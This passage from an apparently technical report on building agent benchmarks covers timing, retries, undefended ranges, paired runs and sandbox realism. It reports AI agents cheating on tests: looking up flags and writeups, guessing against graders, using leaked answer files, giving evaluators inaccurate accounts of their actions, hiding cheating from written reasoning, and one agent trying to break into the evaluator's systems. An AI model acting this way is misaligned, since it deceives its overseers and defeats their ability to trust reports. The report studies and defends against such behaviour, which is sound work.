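Froger and colleagues ran the timed tasks with and without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5 at high effort succeeded on 34.4% of them when thinking time was not counted and on none when it was. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. These models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. But they show that delay can make agents fail even when a task's limit is several minutes, since an agent may need dozens of calls to finish it.

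More reasoning also lowered GPT-5's success on the timed tasks, from 5.2% at minimal effort to zero at high effort, although it raised success on ordinary multi-step tasks from 31.9% to 69.2%. Some of the failures on timed tasks occurred because a few tasks require several actions almost at once, and the test's own agent software performs only one at a time.

### Instant and free calls

A sandbox that responds too quickly can make an agent slower. Desktop sandboxes usually take 2 to 3 seconds to perform an action and return a screenshot. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to a few hundredths of a second at most. GPT-6 Astra's wait for the sandbox to process its actions fell from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task, but its total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the screen had changed. For example, after opening a "Save As" window, the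 agent received a screenshot that didn't show the window and requested another 5.8 seconds later.

If a test treats calls as free and reports only success rates, agents with very different costs can look equal. On a set of OSWorld tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra reached the same top score of 91.6% in almost the same time, but Flash cost $0.11 per task and Astra cost $0.71.

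Those prices cover the model, but real services may also charge for each search, credit check or text message. Gaia2 lets agents read without limit or penalty. Models that made more calls tended to score higher, which might reflect careful work or greater ability. Froger and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a charge for reading, so it is unclear how many tasks an agent would still complete if it had to limit its lookups. They do show how many tasks each model solves within a given budget for model costs, and a builder could add service charges to that calculation.

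### Free retries

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65.1% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance within 50. In deployment, something usually limits the number of attempts, k. A lockout limits k directly, a fee limits it to the budget divided by the fee, and a rate limit restricts it to the number of attempts that fit into the available time. The table applies some invented limits to this agent.

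| Limit | Attempts | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout after 3 failures | 3 | 27.1 |
| $5 per attempt with a budget of $25 | 5 | 41.0 |
| One attempt per hour for 8 hours | 8 | 57.0 |
| None, but the harness stops after 50 attempts | 50 | 99.5 |

A fee can also make the first attempt not worth making. If success is worth $40, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth $4 on average, which is less than the $5 fee.

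The formula works for a single task but not for the average of a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *Realtime-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at low effort succeeded in 42% of its attempts. The formula predicts that it would solve 80% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but it solved 54%. For example, if an agent has an 80% chance of solving one task and no chance of solving another, its average success rate is 40%. In three attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first task but never the second, so the average rises to about 50%, not the 78% that the formula gives for p = 0.4.

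Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of retries in the 40 games where a player who does nothing is harmed. Without a restart, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time and VISTA 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2%, while VISTA stopped improving at 15.8% after about seven restarts. Part of AutoPILOT's advantage came from using fewer calls per attempt, which left more of its budget for retries. If the first loss were final, as it might be in an auction, their win rates would be nearly equal.

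#### Guessing and honest retries

AutoPILOT's restarts are legitimate retries because the agent sees why it lost and can change its program, as a person would. In general, a legitimate retry uses information that deployment also provides, such as an error message or a failed test in the project. It inflates the score only if deployment allows fewer attempts than the sandbox.

An agent can guess against a grader by submitting answers until the harness accepts one, as some agents tried to do with the flags in Cybench. This exploit relies on the grader's verdict on each answer. A real user can't give such a verdict because nobody knows the right answer yet, so the exploit is impossible in deployment even if the user sets no time limit.

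Some real systems reveal whether a guess is right. A login page rejects a wrong four-digit code, so an agent that never repeats a guess would find the right one within 10,000 attempts. If the page locks after three failures, the agent's chance of success is only 0.03%. A sandbox without the lockout would let the agent succeed every time with a method that almost always fails in real use. The bomb game in *GPTNT* does limit failures, since the third mistake ends the game.

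If a builder withholds the grader's verdict until the run ends, the agent can't use it to guess its way to a passing answer. For honest retries, it is better to allow as many as deployment would and also report the first-attempt success rate.

### Test ranges without defenders

Security testers often let agents attack a simulated network, known as a range. If nobody watches the range and alarms have no consequences, the agent can try one weakness after another. In a defended network, someone might notice the failed attempts, block the account and repair the weakness.

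A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt alerts a defender with probability d. If the alert ends the attack, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table compares two invented methods, a noisy one with p = 0.05 and d = 0.2 and a quiet one with p = 0.02 and d = 0.01.

| Method | Undefended, 20 attempts (%) | Defended, until success or an alert (%) |
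|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 64.2 | 20.8 |
| Quiet | 33.2 | 67.1 |

A cyber range without defenders favours noisy attacks, though quiet ones are far more likely to work against a defender. An agent trained or selected on such a range could therefore pick up the wrong habits. The range can also exaggerate what an attack would achieve even when the agent takes no shortcuts, because a defender might detect even a skilful attacker.

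CAISI's results for Cybench and CVE-Bench don't compare the same agents with and without an active defender, so they can't show how many of the successful attacks a defender would have stopped. The dangerous games that Zhao and colleagues used are only a loose substitute, because their opponents punish slow play but don't look for suspicious behaviour.

### Which omissions create an exploit

Each of these omissions can make honest work easier, and each can also reward a strategy that would fail in deployment.

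| Omission | Help for honest work | Strategy that deployment would defeat | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world waits | Good decisions never come too late | Thinking at length in urgent moments | Several, mostly in games |
| Calls are free | Checking costs nothing | Looking up every record | None with service charges |
| Retries are unlimited | The agent can correct its mistakes | Guessing until something works | Games with and without restarts |
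| Nobody defends the network | Skilful attacks go undisturbed | Noisy trial and error | None in CAISI's results |

Whether long thinking on a paused clock is an exploit depends on the purpose of the test. It is acceptable if the test is meant to measure the quality of decisions, as in *GameWorld*, but if the test is meant to predict success in live auctions, it lets the agent avoid the hardest part of them. Pressing a game's own pause button is more clearly an exploit, since it stops a clock that is supposed to run. Zhao and colleagues block that button, much as builders of coding tests have to protect the timer.

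The paired runs measure the total effect of a paused clock, but they don't show how much of it comes from the task being easier and how much from the agent changing its strategy. Tang and colleagues told the agents which clock applied, and Pan and colleagues changed the timing information along with the clock. An agent told that the clock stops while it thinks may think longer. To separate the two effects, a builder could pause the clock without telling the agent and compare the results with runs in which the agent is told.

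## Measuring how much of a score rests on a simplification

Paired runs measure most directly what a simplification adds to a score, but they are expensive, and cheaper checks can find the worst faults first. The table lists four measurements, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Measurement | What it takes | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing or acts at random | A short script and no language model | At least this much of the score is available without the ability |
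| An adversarial audit | People or coding agents who try to break the test | At least this share of the tasks can be exploited |
| A review of trajectories | Reading runs that already exist | At least this many runs used an exploit |
| Paired runs | Running every task at least twice | How much the simplification changes one agent's score, within a margin of error |

### Agents that do nothing or act at random

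*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take part in behavioural experiments, comes with a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Over 100 sessions the script averaged a score of about 31, partly because it always finished the experiment and got full marks for that. An agent that scores 40 is therefore about 9 points above chance. After an earlier round of this test, the builders tightened two checks, dropped one and replaced another, because random key presses had passed them too easily.

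The floor can vary within a single benchmark. A do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks but only 6.0% of its shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the shop figure at 5 of 115 tasks, or 4.3%. Builders should publish the floor for each part of a benchmark, since an average would hide the high floor on the airline tasks.

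The opposite check is to submit a correct solution, which should pass. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes a kit for testing small coding agents and applies both checks to 580 bug-fixing tasks. The reference patch passed on all of them, but an empty patch also passed on one task, which Nguyen removed. A third check is to introduce one error into a successful run. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* replayed a τ-bench run with one wrong database entry, the grader correctly lowered the score from 1 to 0.

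These checks cost almost nothing, but they miss any exploit that takes more than an empty, random or slightly damaged answer.

### Audits before release

An adversarial audit, such as BenchJack's, looks for exploits that take some skill. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it covers only the attacks somebody thought of.

To test Nguyen's kit, for example, AI agents wrote scripted attacks on the container in which the tested agent runs, and other AI agents then searched for openings the scripts had missed. The first version blocked all 52 scripted attacks but still had four serious openings. In one, the host machine installed the project that the agent had edited, which ran the agent's setup file outside the container. The second version blocked all 60 attacks but also had four serious openings, and the third blocked all 98 but had one. The final version blocked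 all 200, and the search found no serious openings.

All nine openings involved something the host shared with the container, such as files, disk space or the server that runs the model. An auditor therefore needs access to the whole harness, and someone other than the person who wrote the defences should also attack them.

### How much a review of trajectories misses

Reviewing trajectories shows what agents did, rather than what they could have done. It needs no new runs, though it works best if it starts early. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. They discovered only when they analysed the logs that one agent's software for τ-bench had leaked data into the test, and they had to discard its results.

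Most teams can't read that many trajectories, so they use language models as scanners. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* compared two scanners with human reviewers. A scanner based on GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the runs in which reviewers saw that the agent had access to the answer, and one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42%. They also flagged 16% and 5%, respectively, of the runs in which reviewers saw no clear violation.

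False alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs used a leaked answer. The GPT-5.4 scanner would flag about 35 of them, along with 152 of the other 950. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, so people have to check the flags before reporting a rate.

The misses matter when a review finds nothing. If a share v of all runs contains a violation and the reviewer detects a share s of the violations, the chance of finding none in n runs is

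P = (1 − v × s)ⁿ

To rule out a violation rate of 5% with reasonable confidence, *Automated Transcript Analysis* recommends about 75 runs for a human reviewer who detects 80% of violations and 120 for a scanner that detects half. In both cases, if the true rate were 5%, the probability of detecting no violations would be just under 0.05. For a scanner that detects only 42%, the same formula gives about 142 runs.

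Some faults, such as those in the grader's code, do not appear in a trajectory. Others are visible but hard to judge. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one task required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels in the final plot. GPT-5.4 ran none of the scripts and read the labels from the plotting script instead. Its answer was correct, so only the trajectory showed that it had not reproduced the research.

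Comparing trajectories can reveal problems that reading single runs would miss. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat, a tool that groups similar trajectories and lets an agent search the groups. Using it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found that the top-ranked submission's software had given the model a file of notes, which on two tasks clearly contained the exact answer. When they replaced every run that referred to this file with the result of the next-best submission using the same model, the top submission's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to fourteenth. This may overcorrect, since some of the notes could have been ordinary advice.

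### Dreadnode's study of 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, is the most thorough review of this kind. It tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. The agents had a shell, Python and tools for searching and reading the web. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts. The first prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The strict prompt listed the forbidden actions and set automatic failure as the penalty.

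The team audited all 1,518 trajectories. A judge model read each one, and a program searched for telltale commands and phrases, because the judge tended to miss signs deep in runs of more than 100 messages. Where the two disagreed, the judge reviewed the case again, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. The analysis leaves out one model's 23 runs under the standard prompt, in most of which the model stopped without doing anything.

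| | No rule | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passed (%) | 41.5 | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Passed with no sign of cheating (%) | 26.1 | 36.0 | 34.4 |
| Tried to cheat, successfully or not (%) | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |

Without a rule, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models tried to cheat at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues call the share of passes without cheating the solve rate and recommend reporting it next to the pass rate.

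The solve rate is a poor estimate of ability. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly, for a solve rate of 35%. Under the standard rule it passed 20, all cleanly, for a solve rate of 87%, so it could evidently have solved most of the puzzles it had cheated on. On two other puzzles, none of the models' 18 passes across the three prompts was clean, so there the cheating probably did make up for a lack of ability. A count of cheated passes can't distinguish puzzles a model could have solved without cheating from those it couldn't.

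The definition of cheating is also broad. A web search counts as a sign of cheating if the query contains a word such as "writeup", even if the search returns nothing useful, and a pass counts as cheated if the run contains any such sign. In the runs without a rule, the label is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent was willing to break one.

The strict prompt reduced cheating, but eight models still had cheated passes, 11 in total. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for the flag in its own sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have shifted some agents from one method to the other. However, the rise is small, each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, and the researchers estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about 4 of 23 puzzles.

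### Why three audits of Cybench disagree

Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating.

| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | All 40 | Cheating on 13 | 23 of medium difficulty |
| Models | From 2025 or earlier, cheating by 2 | Cheating by 4 | 22, most of them newer, cheating by 21 |
| Web access | Through the shell and Python | In at least some runs | Also through search and page-reading tools |
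| What counts | Success due to cheating, confirmed by people | Success after finding a published solution or overwriting tests | Any sign of cheating |
| Result | 0.3% of all runs | 3.4% of successful runs (16 of 464) | 37.1% of successful runs (78 of 210) |

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs, including the many in which the agent failed. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which is less than half of 37.1% but still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

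Kouremetis and colleagues attribute their higher cheating rates to looking for more kinds of cheating, counting failed attempts, and running a baseline without any rule. Counting failed attempts affects the 33.0% figure but not the 37.1% figure, which covers only passes. The missing rule doesn't explain the difference from CAISI's results either, because CAISI's earlier Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags.

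Newer models with better web tools seem a more likely cause. CAISI confirmed only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which were among the more capable models it tested. Dreadnode's looser definition must also have contributed, since CAISI counted a run only if the cheating produced the solution. No study has changed these factors one at a time. Applying Dreadnode's definition to CAISI's old trajectories would at least show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

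### Attempts detected by UK AISI

UK AISI published its own cheating rates in July 2026 for security tasks with a defined scope and explicit rules. It used a language model as a monitor to read each full trajectory and label both the run and its individual actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it misses by testing it on ones people had already identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates by model.

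| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

These rates are lower bounds on cheating attempts, and they don't measure how much any score rose. UK AISI reviews trajectories by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

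Asking the agent what it did takes fewer resources than running a monitor, but it did not work. The models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The agents' written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model controls when it writes any. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action. An auditor needs the record of commands and network connections, with the agent's written reasoning as a supplement.

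In one incident, a configuration error made a task impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Submitting the reference solution beforehand would probably have exposed the error.

### How to score a run that cheated

Once a review finds cheated runs, the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. This choice moved METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

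Scoring a cheated run as a failure or a success means guessing whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Leaving these runs out can also bias the score, because agents don't cheat on a random selection of tasks.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If an evaluator can remove the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, the agent's result without the shortcut replaces the assumption.

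### A paired run with invented counts

Suppose a builder tests an agent on 200 bug-fixing tasks, first with network access and then without it. The model, the prompt, the time limit and the agent's software must stay the same. Even small differences in the software can matter. τ-bench, for example, comes with several kinds of agent software, and one ends the run after a badly formed tool call, while another lets the run continue.

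| | Passed without network | Failed without network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with network | 118 | 26 | 144 |
| Failed with network | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The score falls from 72% to 64%. The 118 tasks that the agent passed both times and the 46 that it failed both times contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the b = 26 tasks passed only with the network and the c = 10 passed only without it:

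d = (b − c) / n = (26 − 10) / 200 = 0.08

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of this difference, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(36 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.029

The 95% confidence interval is d ± 1.96 × SE, or about 2 to 14 percentage points. The network probably raised the score, but the builder can't tell whether by a little or a lot.

A sign test gives a similar result. If the network made no difference, each of the 36 changed tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would occur about 1% of the time.

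Testing both conditions on the same tasks makes the result more precise. If the builder had tested the two conditions on different sets of 200 tasks and got the same scores, the interval would have run from about −1 to 17 points, because one set might have been harder.

### Noise between identical runs

Blocking the network rarely helps an agent, so most of the 10 tasks passed only without the network were probably passed by luck. An agent that solves a task half the time will often pass it in one run and fail it in the next. The same kind of luck should account for a similar number of the 26.

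In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three open-weight models in 12 set-ups and ran all 500 tasks ten times in each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next token did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs with this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second fixed the bug.

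Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs each of two agents needs for a real difference to show up 80% of the time. With the typical variation they observed, the figures are:

| Real difference (points) | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

The same numbers are a rough guide when one agent is tested in two sandboxes. A smaller benchmark needs more runs, because luck on single tasks averages out less. Stronger agents' scores may vary less than these models' scores, so a builder should measure the noise by running the agent in the unchanged sandbox a few times.

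Nguyen did this with a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. When the unchanged agent ran again on the same 128 tasks, its score moved by 1.17 points. Over eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35.

Dropping awkward tasks after seeing such results can lead to accepting changes that don't help. Nguyen simulated a rule for accepting changes to an agent and applied it to changes with no effect. With a fixed task list, the rule wrongly accepted at most 1.9% of them. Dropping the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes raised this to between 32% and 41%.

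Tasks from the same project also tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 tasks from ten projects provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. Nguyen's comparisons therefore treat each project as a group. The interval in the invented example does not, so it is probably too narrow.

### Honest help lost with the shortcut

Blocking the network, as in Cursor's comparison, removes legitimate help such as documentation along with the shortcuts, so comparing scores with and without network access can't by itself show which loss lowered the score.

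In the invented example, the builder can read the trajectories of the 144 passes with the network. Suppose the agent copied a finished repair in 40 of them. Without the network, it still passed 26 of these 40 tasks and failed 14. It also failed 12 other tasks that it had passed with the network. It had read documentation in 7 of those and had not used the network in the other 5.

These numbers give three estimates of how much the score depends on copying. Subtracting every copied repair leaves 104 passes, or 52%, which is too low because the agent could do most of those tasks without copying. The paired run gives 64%, but the missing documentation also lowered that score. The third estimate counts only the 14 lost tasks that involved copying, and the agent may have failed some of those by chance.

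A third set of runs can separate the two effects. The builder blocks the network but supplies an offline copy of the documentation that contains nothing written after each task's date. If the agent passes 134 tasks, then losing access to the finished repairs accounts for 10 of the lost tasks, or 5 points, and losing the documentation accounts for the other 6, or 3 points. Each difference is smaller than the original 8 points and so harder to distinguish from noise, so the builder needs to repeat all three conditions several times.

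A paired run can also understate how often an agent copied. An agent that can't copy may put more effort into solving the task, as Opus 4.8 apparently did when Dreadnode's prompt forbade searching. Its score then hardly changes, even if it had often copied before. A small difference between the paired runs shows that the agent didn't need the shortcut, but finding out whether it used one requires reading the trajectories.

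### Simplifications with no detectable effect

Some simplifications make no measurable difference to scores, but a small test can easily show no difference by chance. Nguyen built the kit for a competition in which small coding agents repair bugs on the organisers' hardware, and wanted to know which differences between the local sandbox and the official one mattered.

Nguyen checked whether agents' scores depended on being able to run the project's tests. Two agents, both based on a larger Gemma 4 model, tried 30 tasks with and without the programs that run the tests blocked. The first passed 17 tasks when it could run the tests and 19 when it couldn't. The second passed 17 both times, though two tasks passed only when it could run the tests and two others only when it couldn't.

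Thirty tasks can reveal only a very large effect. If five tasks change, all in the same direction, a sign test gives a probability of 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. At least six tasks would have to change that way, or 20 points. Losing the tests could therefore have lowered the agents' scores by several points without Nguyen detecting it. The runs with and without tests also came from different sessions, with different loads on the machine.

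Another difference was speed. The rented machine answered faster than the competition's hardware, which would have given agents more steps within their time limit. Nguyen therefore delayed each reply to the time predicted for the slower hardware:

t = 0.15 + 0.032c + 0.0007n

t is in seconds, c is the number of tokens the model generates, and n is the number of new tokens in the prompt. A 500-token reply to a prompt with 2,000 new tokens should take about 17.6 seconds.

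The emulation reproduced the delay well, as runs took 4% longer than on the real hardware for one agent and 8% longer for another. One agent passed fewer tasks with the emulated delay than on the real hardware (3 of 10 against 6), and the other passed more (17 of 24 against 14). Nguyen had chosen the 24 tasks after seeing earlier results, which favoured the emulated runs. Nguyen concludes that neither comparison supports a claim about the solve rate.

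Nguyen narrowed the range with a larger experiment, whose plan was fixed in advance. It tested four small differences in how the harness presents the conversation to Gemma 4 E4B, using 4,620 runs on 231 tasks. The experiment detected no effect from any of them, and the largest estimate was a loss of 2.1 points. The intervals, widened to allow for testing four differences at once, still include losses of up to 5.1 points and gains of up to 3.5. Readers learn far more from these limits than from a report that says only that a simplification had no effect.

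## Choosing how realistic the sandbox should be

A builder who knows that a simplification distorts the score must still decide how many of the conditions of real use to restore. Testing on the live system is the most realistic option, but that system changes between runs, and the agent could harm people outside the test. The table gives rough ratings for five kinds of environment, though many test sets mix several kinds. A "clone" is a rebuilt imitation of a site, as in *WebHarbor*.

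| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost to build | Cost per run | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | Highest | Poor, because content changes and nobody can reset it | Low at first, then constant repairs | Highest, with fees, supervision and clean-up | High |
| Real application run locally | High inside the application | Good if the version and data stay fixed | High, because someone has to fill it with believable data | Moderate | Low if nothing can leave the sandbox |
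| Clone | Medium, with some functions missing | Very good | High by hand, lower if a model generates it | Low | Low if nothing can leave the sandbox |
| Coded mock | Limited to the rules the builder wrote | Very good | Moderate | Lowest | Low if nothing can leave the sandbox |
| Service simulated by a model | Broad but unreliable | Poor, because replies vary | Lowest | A model fee for every reply | Low if nothing can leave the sandbox |

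The last column depends more on network access than on the kind of environment. A crude mock connected to the open internet can be more dangerous than an exact copy of a bank's systems with no internet connection.

### How quickly live tasks expire

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live websites are realistic but change over time. Copies stay the same, but they leave out pop-ups and delays, and people have to build them by hand.

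Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, shows how quickly tests on live websites go out of date. Yuan and colleagues cite one study in which 12% of a sample of these tasks had expired within a year, and another in which nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. A steady rate of 12% a year would give only about 23% after two years. The studies may have used different samples or standards, so a builder shouldn't plan maintenance around either figure alone.

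A task can also go wrong without visibly breaking. If a shop changes a price, the agent can still find the new price, but the stored reference answer is now wrong.

### Whether generated sites escape the conflict

WebForge tries to get all three properties by having AI agents build the sites. One agent plans a task and its solution, and a second builds a working website from real product data, images and text. A third repairs faults and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and network delays. A fourth follows the planned solution in a browser and checks that it leads to the right answer within 50 actions.

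This pipeline generated 1,260 tasks, of which 934 (74.1%) passed the final check. In a smaller experiment, the pass rate was 51.4% without the steps that revise the plan and repair the site. Nobody had to annotate the tasks by hand, and each site is a folder of static files that anyone can open in a browser. WebForge therefore makes substantial progress on the problems of scale and repeatability.

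Its realism is less certain. A static site has no server, no other customers and no stock that runs out. Shopping carts and completed forms exist only in the agent's browser. The pop-ups and delays follow a checklist, so they may be less frequent or less awkward than those on real sites. The final check may also remove some realistic tasks, because a task fails if the checking agent can't operate a difficult page.

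The design could also create a new shortcut. On some tasks, the site calculates a code from what the agent has done, and the agent reports the code as proof. The program that calculates the code runs in the agent's browser. WebForge encrypts data and scrambles the program to deter cheating, but the browser still has to be able to run it. An agent that worked out the code from the program could skip the task, which would be impossible in a shop that keeps its orders on a server.

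WebForge's main experiments compare 14 model set-ups, with scores ranging from 12.7% to 75.9%. That range shows that the tasks separate strong models from weak ones, but not that the scores predict success on live sites. Testing that would require giving the same agents similar tasks on WebForge and on live sites. Until then, WebForge meets two of the three conflicting demands, but its answer to the third, realism, is only plausible.

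### What Toolathlon gains by running real applications

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, took the opposite approach and used real software. Their benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks involving 32 applications and 604 tools. Some applications are live services, such as Google Sheets, Notion and the database service Snowflake. Others are open-source programs that run in local containers.

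Toolathlon uses this mixture for practical reasons. A believable Gmail inbox needs messages from hundreds of senders, so every team using the benchmark would have to register hundreds of Google accounts and reset the inbox before each run. Toolathlon uses Poste.io, a mail server, in place of Gmail, and the shop software WooCommerce in place of Shopify. It also runs its own copy of Canvas, a course management system, where a script can create dozens of students at once.

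In 72 of the tasks, the agent starts with existing data, such as a full inbox or a database with examples of the expected format, rather than an easier, empty workspace. Requests are short and vague, so the agent has to look at the data to work out what the user wants. Real applications also return very long replies, a problem that a mock returning a few tidy records would hide. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of runs included a tool reply that was too long to handle normally, and most models succeeded less often in those runs.

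For questions whose answers change, such as who owns the most shares in Nvidia, the grader looks up the answer at the time of the test. This keeps the task from expiring, although it can still break if the data source moves.

Some realism is still missing, since Poste.io doesn't have Gmail's interface or its limits, and the local shop takes no real payments. The live services bring back the need for accounts and the risk of unannounced changes. Over three runs, the models' scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 3.1 points. Li and colleagues don't separate the effect of changes in the services from ordinary random variation between an agent's runs, so these figures can't show how much the live services reduce repeatability.

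### The cost of building and running

A graduate student took 4 to 6 hours to write one Toolathlon task, and each round of checks took about 5 more. With a single round, each task would take 9 to 11 hours and the whole set roughly 1,000 to 1,200. According to Yuan and colleagues, TheAgentCompany, which simulates one software company, took about 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, Toolathlon would have cost $50,000 to $60,000 and TheAgentCompany $150,000.

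Running the tests costs much less. The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost an average of $1.84 each, and most models cost under $1 per task on Toolathlon. A machine with 16 processors can run all 108 Toolathlon tasks in about 70 minutes, ten at a time. But Kapoor and colleagues estimate that connecting even a finished benchmark took up to a person-week before they built a shared harness. The harness also spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for a full evaluation from weeks to hours.

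Stopping hopeless runs early can reduce running costs. Shi and colleagues' method cut the number of steps agents took by 17.74% on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, and by 8.40% on SWE-bench Pro. But a test for exploits will miss some of them if it stops runs early, because many agents try to cheat only late in a run, after honest attempts have failed.

Technical problems can also shrink a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If an agent passed 334 of those 477 tasks, or 70%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the 23 missing tasks.

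### How much the hardware moves the score

A local sandbox gives repeatable results only if its hardware stays the same between runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness in six resource configurations, ranging from one where the system stopped any container that exceeded the recommendation, even briefly, to one with no limit.

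| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors (%) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8 | Baseline |
| Up to three times the amount | 2.1 | No change beyond noise |
| No limit | 0.5 | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented accidental crashes, and many of the runs that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. For example, one task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a full set of data-science packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

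The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory, across 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the configurations match. It also recommends that builders give each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

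That advice suits a comparison of models. For a test meant to predict deployment, it is better to set the memory limit the agent will have in real use. Unlimited memory is also a simplification, and a solution that needs 64 gigabytes is useless to someone whose machine has 8.

Even when the hardware is fixed, the model can change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. A builder should therefore record the date and exact model version, and rerun the old baseline alongside any new agent.

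### Restoring only the feature that matters

Stopping an exploit rarely requires a fully realistic environment. Selective realism means restoring the one feature of deployment that would defeat the exploit and leaving the rest of the sandbox unchanged.

| Exploit | Feature to restore | What can stay simple |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a finished repair | No later version exists | The old project and its tests |
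| Refunds more than the customer paid | The real service's limit | Invented customers and instant replies |
| Guesses a login code | A lockout after three failures | The mocked login page |
| Recites a remembered sales figure | New orders before each run | The shop's menus and layout |

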